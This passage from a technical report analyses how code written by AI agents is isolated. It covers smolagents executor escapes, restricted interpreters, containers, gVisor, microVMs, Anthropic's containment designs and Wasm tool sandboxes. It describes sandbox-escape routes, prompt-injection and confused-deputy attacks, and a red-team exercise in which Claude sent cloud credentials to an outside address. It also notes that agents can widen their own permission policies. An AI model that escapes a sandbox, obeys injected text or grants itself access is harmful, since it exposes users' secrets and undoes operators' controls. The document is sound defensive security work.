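4. When the code asks for an attribute of an object, the executor checks for special attributes. Their names begin and end with two underscores, and some of them lead from an object to its class and onwards.
5. The executor inspects the values that operations return. It lets through numbers, strings, lists and other simple types, and blocks modules and functions known to be dangerous, such as those that start programs.
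6. It stops code that performs too many operations or, in recent versions, runs for more than 30 seconds by default.
7. It returns the printed output and the result to the agent, and keeps the variables for the next snippet.

This is more thorough than pysandbox because every operation passes through the executor, not just the ones Stinner thought to block. But the handlers work on ordinary Python objects in the host's process, and those objects still have all the connections that defeated rexec. The executor also combines allowed lists for modules with blocked lists for attributes and functions, much as pysandbox did.

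The import list is also much coarser than a Safe-Tcl alias. The alias for `socket` could allow connections to only one port on one machine, whereas adding the popular `requests` library to the allowed imports lets the model's code contact any address the host can reach. *smolagents@1.25.0*, a list of known flaws from the security company Snyk, includes this as a way to send requests to internal services. The early guide gives the example of a harmless-looking image library that could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures.

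### Escapes from the local executor

A flaw called CVE-2025-5120 became public in July 2025 (CVE numbers identify publicly recorded vulnerabilities). *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an attacker who uses allowed modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The import list worked as intended, but something on the list gave access to something that wasn't on it. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

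The flaw's published severity scores differ considerably on CVSS, the usual scale, which runs from 0 to 10. In the open-source vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives a score of 7.6, while *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives 9.9. The NVD had not assigned a score of its own. Whoever assigned the lower score assumed that a user has to take some action before the attack works and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, while the higher score is based on the opposite assumptions. It is hard to say which assumption about the damage is right without first deciding whether the executor counts as a security boundary. The entries also differ on which versions are affected. The earlier one lists only version 1.14.0, and the later one lists every release up to 1.16.1, so users of version 1.16 who read only the earlier entry could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

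CVE-2025-9959 followed in September 2025. The executor checked special attributes incompletely, so code could still reach them indirectly and get from a harmless function to a class that starts programs. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.6 and notes that an attacker needs a prompt injection to get the agent to write the code. Version 1.21.0 contained a fix, but JFrog, whose researcher found the flaw, advises against using the local executor at all in *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025). It suggests alternatives such as the library's option to run Python compiled to WebAssembly.

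The advice looks sound, because in March 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that the fix was incomplete. The remaining flaw was in the handlers for function calls, `with` statements and augmented assignments such as `x += 1`. All three constructs can make Python call an object's special methods without the program naming them, which is probably why checks on attribute names were not enough. Stinner's attackers had used the mechanism behind `with` in 2013.

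The severity scores for this flaw are even further apart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 2.1, 6.3 and 7.5 under three versions of CVSS. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists 10 under a version for which INCIBE lists 6.3. An operator who patches only flaws above some threshold could reasonably treat this one as an emergency or ignore it, depending on which score they use.

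Snyk lists another code-injection flaw in version 1.25.0, with no fixed release. Code can exploit it by defining an object with its own method for converting itself to text, then having the executor convert the object. As with pysandbox, each repair closed the reported route, and researchers found another through a different feature of the same language.

These flaws are all in one library, and the published records contain no evidence that anyone used them against a real user. But the flaws show that the structural argument applies to a new interpreter written for agents as well as to the old Python modules.

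### What Hugging Face now claims

In its early guide, Hugging Face called the local executor "not watertight". It described the threat as a language model that someone had trained to do harm, which it considered unlikely if users had chosen the model themselves. This reasoning leaves out prompt injection, which doesn't need a malicious model.

Hugging Face came to claim less for its local executor over time. A later version of its *smolagents documentation* called the executor "a first layer of security" and warned that no solution would be completely safe. Hugging Face's announcement of return-value inspection warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe" and recommended a remote sandbox for serious use. The current reference, *Python code executors*, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote sandbox. INCIBE's entry adds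 that the vendor did not respond to a report of the 2026 flaw.

Lowering the claim was honest, and it matches Google's answer to Stinner in 2010. It also means that breaking out of the interpreter no longer counts as a vulnerability, since the interpreter is not claimed to be a sandbox. But according to the guides, agents run code in the user's own environment by default, and a user who never opens the reference page may still believe that the rebuilt interpreter protects the machine. Nearly all of that code is untrusted, because a language model wrote it and may have read hostile text first.

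Running the code remotely doesn't fully protect the host either. According to the early guide, a remote sandbox made it "impossible for the code to affect your local environment". But Corgea's list of advisories for the library includes CVE-2025-14931, a flaw in the remote executor with a score of 10.0. The problem was unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding objects from stored or transmitted data without guarding against hostile content. Loading data in pickle, Python's usual format for this, can run code, so hostile code in a sandbox can attack a host that loads pickled data from it. Smolagents now uses JSON, a plain data format, unless the user turns pickle on.

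### A smaller language

The stronger way to build an in-language sandbox is to give the script no host objects. The interpreter keeps its own representation of numbers, strings and lists, and the language has no features for exploring anything else. The script can affect the outside world only through functions the host provides, which accept and return plain data. An attacker then has to find a bug in the interpreter or in one of those functions. Both are much smaller targets than the whole of Python, and small enough to review. Safe-Tcl used the same arrangement, with aliases in place of tools. Current examples include Starlark, a small Python-like language used mainly to configure software builds, and Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python made by the company Pydantic.

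*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) measured a related design built at the bank Capital One. An operator specifies which parts of Python's grammar, which functions and which packages the model may use. The system parses the model's code and rejects it if the syntax tree contains anything outside that subset. It then executes the tree node by node, with limits such as how deeply loops can be nested, and sends calls to outside tools through a separate proxy service. If it blocks something, another language model tells the model that wrote the code why, and that model can try again.

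The team took 164 short programming problems with harmless solutions and had a language model insert faults into them. Human reviewers removed the poor examples, leaving 470 unsafe programs in twelve classes, such as reading a password file, loading untrusted data and looping forever. STELP blocked all 470 and correctly ran 98.1% of the harmless programs, all but about three. CodeShield, a Meta scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

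The perfect score does not show that an attacker couldn't escape. The team wrote the configuration by hand to permit just what the harmless programs needed, then tuned it slightly. Most unsafe programs failed because they called a function or imported a package that the configuration did not permit. In the examples for the twelve classes, the program either uses something dangerous directly or contains an ordinary programming fault. None shows a script reaching a forbidden object through a permitted one, as in the smolagents escapes. STELP also passes its checked code to the standard Python interpreter, so it is closer in structure to smolagents than to a language with no host objects. A contest like the one that ended pysandbox would be a better test of whether an attacker could escape.

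Across 262 programs, STELP typically added only 0.19 milliseconds of running time, although the mean was 4.93 milliseconds and the worst case was 520. Loops slowed down the most. The delay would not matter for an agent that spends its time waiting for web services, but it might for one that does heavy computation.

It is harder to judge how much of the Python that models ordinarily write would run in STELP. It gave the right output for all 361 programs in a second test, but the team had picked those programs because they fitted the configuration. Data analysis depends on large libraries, often written in C, and a small interpreter either can't load them or has to trust all of their code.

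A restricted language may be more practical for models than for people. A programmer who can't delete a dictionary entry gets annoyed and switches the sandbox off, while a model uses the error message to rewrite the code. When Shinde and colleagues let a model revise its blocked programs, it repaired 90.2% of them in fewer than two retries, though about 8% needed more than ten. This is a change from the 1990s and the best reason to reconsider small languages.

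Retrying a program can repeat actions it has already taken. In one STELP example, a plan calls several legitimate tools and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the plan at that line, after the earlier calls have run. If one of those calls had booked a flight, a corrected second attempt might book it again.

A small interpreter therefore suits an agent that mostly combines the results of a few tools, such as one that looks up orders and drafts replies to customers. Such an agent needs variables, conditions and loops, but no file system. The agent with the failing test needs the project's real interpreter, its libraries and a command shell, none of which a small language can provide, so its operator has to put the boundary around the whole process.

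## How well do containers, user-space kernels and microVMs isolate agent code?

The agent with the failing test runs a shell, compilers and other people's libraries, so its operator has to confine whole processes, whatever language the code uses. The operating system or a virtual machine can do that. Both depend on software that has bugs, so designers often put one boundary inside another. Google's Native Client is an early example.

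### Native Client's two sandboxes

Native Client let a web page run compiled machine code, as ActiveX had, but without requiring the user to trust the code's author. In *Native Client*, Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) describe its two sandboxes. The inner one controlled what the code could do within its process, and the outer one controlled which system calls the process could make.

In the inner sandbox, a validator first inspected each downloaded module and rejected any that contained a forbidden instruction, such as one that calls the operating system. Forbidden instructions are hard to find in x86 code because instructions differ in length, and a jump into the middle of one can start a different, hidden instruction. Native Client therefore allowed no instruction to cross a 32-byte boundary and required modules to round every computed jump address down to such a boundary. The validator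 could then find every instruction that a module might execute. The processor's memory segments kept the module's reads and writes inside a 256 MB region.

If a bug in the validator let a forbidden instruction through, the module could make system calls, but the outer sandbox would still check them. The inner sandbox also helped protect against flaws in the operating system, because a module that could not make system calls had little chance to exploit them. The journal version of *Native Client* gives this as a reason for the inner sandbox, on the assumption that the operating system had defects.

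Their caution was justified, because tests with random instructions and altered programs exposed critical defects in early versions of the validator, even though it had fewer than 600 C statements. On a standard set of benchmarks, Native Client's rules slowed the code by about 5% on average and 13% at worst. Yee and colleagues measured this without the outer sandbox, so the figures don't include any slowdown it adds.

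A second layer of isolation helps only if the same flaw can't defeat both layers. For example, running a container inside another container adds little protection against a bug in the kernel they share.

### Process sandboxes

Suppose a planted comment leads the model to write a script that opens the developer's login key, a file in the home directory. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only that the developer's account may read the file, so the script gets the key. Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs each handle this request differently.

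The lightest option is a process sandbox, where the code runs as an ordinary process on the host and the host's kernel applies extra rules to it. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, containing only the directories the caller has chosen. If the key's directory isn't among them, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks each operation against a written policy. A process sandbox keeps the script from reading the key only if the policy blocks access to the key and the kernel enforces that policy correctly.

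Claude Code sandboxes commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, commands can by default write only to the current project but can read the entire computer except certain denied directories. The script could therefore read the login key unless the key's directory was denied. A user can prevent this by denying read access to the home directory and then allowing it again for the project.

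Under the default rules, a readable key is safe only as long as the script can't send it anywhere. A proxy outside the sandbox allows connections only to approved domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the network limits also depend on the file limits, because code that can alter the system could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start. If the model tries to read the key with the harness's own file-reading tool, the sandbox doesn't apply, and only the permission rules determine whether the read is allowed. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also retry it outside if the user approves. Administrators can turn off both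 fallbacks, and an operator who relies on the sandbox for security should do so.

### Containers and the flaws in runc

A container combines several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give its processes their own file tree, process list and network connections. Control groups cap their use of the processor and memory. A filter called seccomp-bpf restricts which system calls the processes can make.

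In a container, the script's request to open the key goes directly to the host's kernel, which looks for the path in the container's own file tree. If the operator has shared only the project folder, the key isn't there. The system-call filter keeps the script away from rarely used parts of the kernel, where a bug might allow an escape, but it doesn't protect the key, because it has to let programs open files.

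That purpose conflicts with compatibility. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An operator who allows fewer system calls makes the host safer but breaks some programs. The choice is awkward for a coding agent because nobody knows in advance which packages the model will install. The kernel code behind the allowed calls also has to be free of exploitable bugs. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape from a container.

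The program that sets up the container also has to be correct. Docker and most other container systems use runc for this. In January 2024, its maintainers fixed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in which runc left a reference to a host directory open while starting a container. A malicious container image could use the reference to reach the host's files, even though the kernel worked as designed. In November 2025, the maintainers fixed three more flaws in how runc prepares a container's files and mounts. These flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, could also allow escapes.

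An attacker has to know about such flaws and write code that exploits them, and a language model may be able to do both. In a 2026 benchmark, models exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in test containers.

Putting containers inside virtual machines limits what code can reach if it escapes its container. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this in the first version of Lambda, its service for running customers' functions. Each customer had separate virtual machines, with containers inside them to isolate that customer's functions from each other, so a function that broke out of its container could reach only the same customer's work.

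### gVisor's user-space kernel

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary process that carries out the container's system calls with its own code. When the script tries to open the login key, gVisor looks for the path among the files the operator has made available. The key isn't one of them, so gVisor returns an error without passing the request to the host.

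gVisor mainly protects against bugs in the host's kernel. If Linux has a bug in some obscure system call, the script can't trigger it by making that call, because gVisor handles the call instead. An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the limited part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. As in Native Client, the two layers are different code, so one bug is unlikely to break both.

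Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor's handling of system calls slows programs that make many of them, though he gives no figures. A test suite that opens thousands of small files would be slowed more than one that mostly computes. Programs will also fail if they need a Linux feature that gVisor doesn't imitate.

Switching to gVisor can be easy for operators who already use containers. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, they can select it with one setting. The same setting can select Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a microVM.

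### MicroVMs

AWS wrote Firecracker to replace the containers in Lambda. Each microVM has a complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, and untrusted code can use all of it. The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted too, because an attacker might take it over.

When the script tries to open the login key, the guest kernel looks for the path on the microVM's virtual disk. If a file exists there, the guest kernel requests its blocks by number, and the Firecracker process reads them from a disk image on the host. File names from the guest never reach the host's kernel. The developer's key is not in the image, so no request from the guest can refer to it.

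Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared folders for security. File systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can only request blocks doesn't interact directly with much of the host's file system code.

A virtual machine's boundary holds only if the processor's virtualisation features and two pieces of software work correctly. One is KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which has about 120,000 lines of code. The other is the program that creates the virtual machine and imitates its hardware. QEMU, the usual choice, has over 1.4 million lines and can imitate more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and offers only disks, network cards, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller.

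Firecracker also has an outer layer, called the jailer, which restricts the Firecracker process on the host in case a bug lets the guest run its own code inside it. The process has already given up its privileges, can access only an almost empty directory, and can use only 24 system calls and 30 kinds of device request. An attacker who takes over the process still needs another flaw to go further. But a flaw in KVM could bypass the jailer, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

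Two microVMs on one machine also share its processor, and code in one can sometimes infer secrets in the other from timing. Firecracker's guidance recommends turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on one processor core at once, and taking several similar precautions. Agache and colleagues consider them all necessary in a public cloud but accept that less exposed hosts may skip some. A developer who runs one microVM on a laptop has less reason to take them.

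### What the stronger boundaries cost

The figures below come from different machines and years, so they don't support an exact ranking of the designs. The last row describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. Prasakis built it and compared it with similar products in *SideKernel* (2026).

| Boundary | Start-up | Running cost | Incompatible software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox in Claude Code | No container to start | "Minimal"; some file operations slightly slower | Docker and the file-watching tool watchman | Anthropic |
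| Container | Milliseconds | Traditionally considered minimal | Programs that need blocked system calls | Agache and colleagues |
| gVisor | No figure | Slower with many system calls; no figure | Programs that need missing Linux features | Podala Narasimha on running cost |
| Firecracker microVM | 125 to 150 milliseconds | About 3 MB of memory each, and slower disk and network access | Windows, and software that needs special hardware | Agache and colleagues |
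| SideKernel microVM | Not measured | Not measured | Native Mac applications and some Mac commands | Prasakis |

Firecracker's start-up time depends on a stripped-down kernel, and the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. The tests also used a first program that only reported that it was running, and most tests had no network connection. An agent needs the project's code and libraries before it can work, and copying those will often take longer than starting the microVM. Lambda avoids the start-up delay by keeping a few microVMs running, and Podala Narasimha describes similar pools for agents. Since a call to a language model often takes several seconds, start-up time is now a weak argument against microVMs.

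Disk speed may matter more. Firecracker reached about 52 MB per second for small random reads on hardware capable of 1 GB per second. Network transfers ran at about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. The measurements date from 2020, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve both speeds. But installing packages and running tests involve many small files, so an operator should time the agent's real work before choosing.

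Reusing a sandbox saves time but leaves data behind. Lambda keeps a microVM for up to 12 hours and runs the same function in it many times, so variables from one call are still there for the next. It never gives that microVM to a different function. IBM's testers found customer files in later containers on the chatbot platform, which shows why an agent service similarly needs to avoid reusing one user's sandbox for another. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session.

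### SideKernel and its users

MicroVMs are harder to use on a developer's laptop than on a cloud server, because the developer wants to edit the same files as the agent. Prasakis surveyed 80 people to find out what discouraged them from using sandboxes. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in an isolated environment and 35 had never done so. Among those 35, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

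A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects use outside the survey to be lower than the 38% it found. But 7 of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox said their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Some of them may already have been running commands in a process sandbox, which the survey didn't count.

Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network ports to work, and sharing files. SideKernel addresses these complaints. One command starts a new microVM and shares the current folder in both directions. The script that looks for the login key finds nothing, because the rest of the Mac's files are not visible in the guest. A small proxy on the Mac adds the Claude credential to requests, so the agent can use the model without holding the credential.

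Prasakis then ran 23 yes-or-no tests of such features on SideKernel and four similar products. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. None of the five notified programs in the sandbox when a file changed on the Mac. Many tools rely on these notifications to rerun tests automatically. SideKernel was the only one that couldn't limit internet access to chosen sites. Its only restriction blocks everything except Anthropic's service.

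The scores are weak evidence about security because the tests check whether features such as image pasting exist, not whether an attacker could escape. Prasakis also built SideKernel, wrote the tests and judged the results himself, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. Nobody has formally reviewed the security of SideKernel's code.

Some of SideKernel's conveniences also weaken its isolation. The shared folder brings back the file-sharing code that Firecracker left out, and the agent can change or destroy anything in that folder. When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac. The `save` command, which keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, runs inside the guest. Prasakis assumes that the agent there may be hostile, and a hostile agent could presumably use `save` to leave something behind for the next session.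 These choices may still be reasonable, because people might refuse to use a less convenient sandbox.

### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a different boundary for each of three products. Anthropic chose each boundary based on where the code runs and whether the user can judge what it does.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and uses a new file system for each session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. Anthropic concentrated its security reviews on the newer software it had written around gVisor, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

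Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine in the process sandbox described above. Anthropic considered combining the sandbox with approvals workable because developers can usually read shell commands. An internal exercise in February 2026 showed a limit of relying on developers. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

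The third product, Claude Cowork, is a desktop assistant for office work. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a local virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The guest can access a folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder, while credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent gained full control of the guest.

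A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and one inside the shared folder might point to the developer's login key. The software therefore has to follow the link before checking whether the path is allowed. If it checks first, it could approve a link inside the folder that leads to a file outside it.

The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from its owner's security team. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, but this software could not detect what happened inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

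### Moving the harness out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside could grant exceptions to the boundary, whereas Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Code the model writes still runs in the virtual machine.

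Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it changed. Some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host, so they could never have run inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts file and network access for the code it runs. This seems right for the script that looks for the login key. But the harness is more exposed than before, because it handles text that an attacker may have written, and a flaw in it could now affect the host directly.

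The change to MCP servers gives up more protection, because a local server on the host can read the login key, which the model's own code can't. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. An operator can restore some protection by running a server inside the open-source process sandbox that Claude Code uses.

### Which parts failed

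Anthropic found that established isolation technology held in all three products, but software it had written itself failed. In the most consequential incident, its own network proxy let data leave through an approved service. Researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings, which could run a command, before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting to read the settings until the user had agreed.

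This is one company's account of its own products, and "held" means only that the company knows of no successful attack. But IBM's test of the GitHub assistant supports the account, because the testers reached internal storage without breaking out of the container. Agents being tested have also reached outside systems, as in the 2026 Hugging Face incident that Prasakis cites.

The flaws in runc suggest that established components don't all deserve equal trust. Many companies had used runc for years before the 2024 flaw came to light. gVisor and Firecracker deserve more trust because they expose less of the host to untrusted code, in addition to being well tested. An operator who has chosen one of them should spend most of the remaining effort on securing the parts added around it, such as proxies, shared folders and servers left running on the host.

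## What does WebAssembly add for agent tools?

When Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, those servers gained access to everything the user's account can reach. Most tools need very little of that access. A weather tool, for example, has to contact one website and perhaps save the answers. WebAssembly lets a host isolate each tool separately without starting a virtual machine for each one.

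### How Wasm confines a module

A Wasm module contains instructions for an abstract machine, much as a Java applet did. A program called a runtime validates the module, usually compiles it to machine code, and runs it. Most of the agent tools described here use Wasmtime, a runtime from an industry group called the Bytecode Alliance.

Each module has its own linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. Compiling C code to Wasm turns every pointer into a position in that block. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that the runtime keeps every access within bounds and never shows the module a real memory address. The runtime also keeps return addresses out of the module's reach. These addresses tell the processor where to continue after a function ends, and attackers often overwrite them in ordinary C programs.

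Native Client had to look for forbidden instructions hidden inside other instructions. Wasm avoids that problem because a module can't jump to an arbitrary address. It calls functions by their number in a table, and the runtime checks that the number exists and that the function takes the expected argument types. If either check fails, the runtime stops the module.

A module cannot make system calls either. It can affect the outside world only through functions it imports from the host. A module with no imports can compute, use up time and memory, and return a result.

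These rules protect the host from the module, but attackers can still exploit bugs inside the module. Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel found in *Everything Old is New Again* (2020) that many classic memory errors remain exploitable inside a Wasm module, including some that modern defences block in ordinary programs. Suppose a weather tool written in C mishandles an overlong reply from the weather service. The reply could overwrite other data in the tool's memory, and an attacker could then use every function the host had given the tool.

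### WASI and typed interfaces

Useful tools need files or a network, and WASI provides standard functions for both. According to WASI's *Security*, code under WASI has no ambient authority. A module starts with no access to the outside world, even if the runtime runs under an account that can read everything.

In the first version of WASI, the host opens certain directories before the module starts and gives it a numbered handle for each. The module can read only from a handle it already has or a file it has opened through one. Any other number it tries refers to nothing, because the host looks up handles in a table that belongs to that module.

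The second version is built on the component model, in which a component is a Wasm module with a typed description of what it provides and requires, written in a small language called WIT. A weather component's description might provide one function, `get-weather`, which takes a location as text and returns either text or an error. If the component uses files, networking, environment variables or a clock, each appears as a separate import, so a reviewer can read the list of imports in the file before running it.

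Developers can also combine components, which don't share memory and exchange values only through their declared interfaces. *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin* (McDonald, 2025) shows a single MCP server made from a Rust component that adds and subtracts and a Python component that reverses text.

An import list is still fairly coarse. It shows that a weather component may make web requests, but not which sites it will contact. The host needs a more specific policy to control that.

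### A weather tool in Wassette

Microsoft released Wassette, an open-source MCP server that runs Wasm components as tools, in August 2025. When an agent loads a component, Wassette reads its interface and offers each of its functions to the model as a tool. Microsoft's *Core Concepts* gives a weather component as an example, with a policy that allows three things:

- reading and writing files in `/tmp/cache`
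- contacting `api.weather.com`
- reading the environment variable `API_KEY`

Wassette denies everything else. When a user asks about the weather in Atlanta, a permitted request goes like this:

1. The model emits a call to the component's `get-weather` tool with "Atlanta" as the location, and the harness passes the call to Wassette.
2. Wassette runs the function in Wasmtime under the component's policy.
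3. The component reads the key from its environment and asks the host to send a web request to `api.weather.com`.
4. That address is on the list, so the host sends the request and returns the reply.
5. The component saves the reply in its cache directory and returns a line of text, which the harness adds to the model's input.

Suppose the component's publisher has added code to send the key to their own server. The component calls the same web function with a different address. Wassette finds no match in the policy, and the component gets an error. If the component tries to open the developer's login key, that also fails, because the policy allows file access only to the cache directory.

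The component's owner may never learn of either attempt. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* describes a refusal as expected behaviour that raises no security exception, and directs users to the debugging log to see it. An operator has to check that log to find out that a weather tool has tried to read login keys.

The policy also leaves some risks. The component receives the key itself, so it can copy the key into its cache or into the text it returns to the model. A proxy that added the key to outgoing requests, like the one in SideKernel, would avoid this. Wildcards are also a problem. Microsoft's list of commonly needed domains includes `*.amazonaws.com`, and anyone can rent storage at an address that matches it, though Microsoft advises users to avoid wildcards and grant only what a component needs.

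### A capability system or an access list?

Microsoft calls Wassette's security "capability-based". A directory handle in WASI is a capability in the strict sense, since a module can't forge one. With an access list, by contrast, the program names whatever it wants, and the host checks whether that program may have it.

Wassette's policy file is an access list. The weather component names a website as ordinary text, and the host compares the text with the entries for that component. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* mentions "allow/deny lists" in its description of the capability model. Wassette's implementation mixes access lists with handles. *Permission System Design* (Mossaka, 2025) describes how Wassette keeps a template of WASI settings for each component, so an entry for a directory presumably becomes a handle.

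WASI has moved slightly away from strict capabilities. In its second version, a component had to pass a network handle to each function that opened a connection or looked up an address. The third version drops that handle, so once the host grants network access, all the component's code has it. This is easier for programmers, but they can no longer limit network access to one part of a component by giving only that part the handle.

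The distinction matters when a well-behaved tool receives a hostile request. In a confused-deputy attack, someone who lacks authority tricks a program into misusing its own. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes how an attacker's input can cause a harmless MCP tool to use its legitimate access to files or networks. If an access list lets a file-reading component read the whole workspace, the component can open any file there, whoever chose the file name. If the caller instead had to supply a handle to one file, the component could read only that file.

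Wassette also grants permissions to a component rather than to a task. If a user lets a component contact a site to summarise one article, Wassette stores the permission and restores it after a restart. The component keeps that access until someone revokes it, even if the next request has nothing to do with the site.

### Who may widen the policy

Wassette also lets the agent change the policy. Microsoft's *Built-in Tools* lists functions that grant a component access to a directory, a website or an environment variable, and the agent can call them like any other tool. Microsoft recommends usually granting permissions this way, with the user asking in plain English and the model picking the function.

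A model that follows injected text could pick the same function. If text on a web page led it to let the weather component contact an attacker's server, the policy would permit the theft that Wassette had blocked before. The function's only documented inputs are the component and the website, and neither shows that a person agreed. In Microsoft's demonstration, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, displayed a dialog before the new permission took effect. That check seems to depend on the harness, which a user may have set to approve tool calls automatically.

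Microsoft's launch post also warns that agents sometimes get stuck after a permission is denied, and suggests telling them "please fix the permission errors". An agent can follow that instruction by granting whatever permissions the component requested.

This resembles the flaw in Amp, which could edit the settings file that restricted it. A host can largely prevent this by hiding the grant functions from the model and having a person change permissions from the command line. But an agent with an unrestricted shell could run the same command, or edit the policy file, which Wassette stores next to the component. Mossaka's design left signatures for policy files to future work. Wassette's policy therefore firmly limits the component, but it limits the agent as firmly only if the agent's other tools can't change the policy.

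### What has changed since the Java applet

Java applets and Wasm modules both rely on the host to check the code before running it. They differ mainly in what the code can call.

An applet ran with the whole Java library available, so confining it depended on every sensitive function in that library calling the SecurityManager. A Wasm module has no such library. If the host doesn't supply a function for opening files, the module can't open them through a library function that lacks a permission check.

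*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes an extreme case of this, a research system called ToolPro. A model writes a short program that combines several operations of a web service, and the server compiles it into a Wasm module whose only import is CALL. The program passes CALL the operation to run, its arguments, and the kind of effect, such as a write. The server can check every effect at that one point.

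ToolPro also uses CALL to keep a corrected program from repeating an action such as booking a flight, a problem that Capital One's STELP left open. ToolPro records the result of each completed write. When the model's program fails and the server runs a repaired version, CALL returns the recorded result instead of repeating the write.

Imported functions run outside the sandbox with the host's authority, so a mistake in one can undo the confinement even when the import list is narrow. A typed interface also doesn't restrict the content of the text a tool returns to the model. A hostile `get-weather` component can return a forecast followed by instructions for the agent. Wasmtime neutralises control characters that a module prints to a terminal, since some terminals treat them as commands, but it has no comparable filter for text addressed to a language model.

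### Flaws in the runtime

On 9 April 2026, the Wasmtime team published twelve security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two described critical flaws that let code escape the sandbox. The team had found eleven of the twelve flaws in three weeks with tools built on language models (Bytecode Alliance, *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, 2026).

One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on Arm processors. Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory on the Julia programming language's security site, describes how the compiler could calculate the same address in two ways, so that the runtime checked one result and used the other. With certain memory settings, a module could pass the check and still read or write the host's memory.

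Researchers had formally verified this part of Cranelift, proving mathematically that its translation rules were correct. The proof was sound for the older code, but nobody had updated its model for the later compiler version that introduced the bug. After updating the model, the team found the same error through verification.

Three other flaws came from the component model. When one component passes text to another that stores it in a different format, Wasmtime has to convert the text. The team's automated tests had covered this conversion with valid text but not invalid text. Typed interfaces make tools easier to combine, but they add conversion code that the host has to trust.

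stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* lists 62 flaws in Wasmtime for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 3 for 2025. One of them, CVE-2026-115889, was published in October with a severity score of 9.9. An extremely large function could make older versions of Cranelift generate wrong code on any type of processor. Many of the other flaws only let a module crash the host.

The Bytecode Alliance says some of the April flaws were old, and the default compiler on Intel-type processors, the most widely used configuration, had neither of that month's critical flaws. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Wasmtime became twenty times worse in a year. But attackers can use similar tools to search the same public code, and the count is a reason to update quickly and to distrust claims of perfection. Also in April, *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial agents, promised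 that Wasm would provide "bulletproof isolation" and described hostile code as "permanently trapped".

### Flaws in host functions

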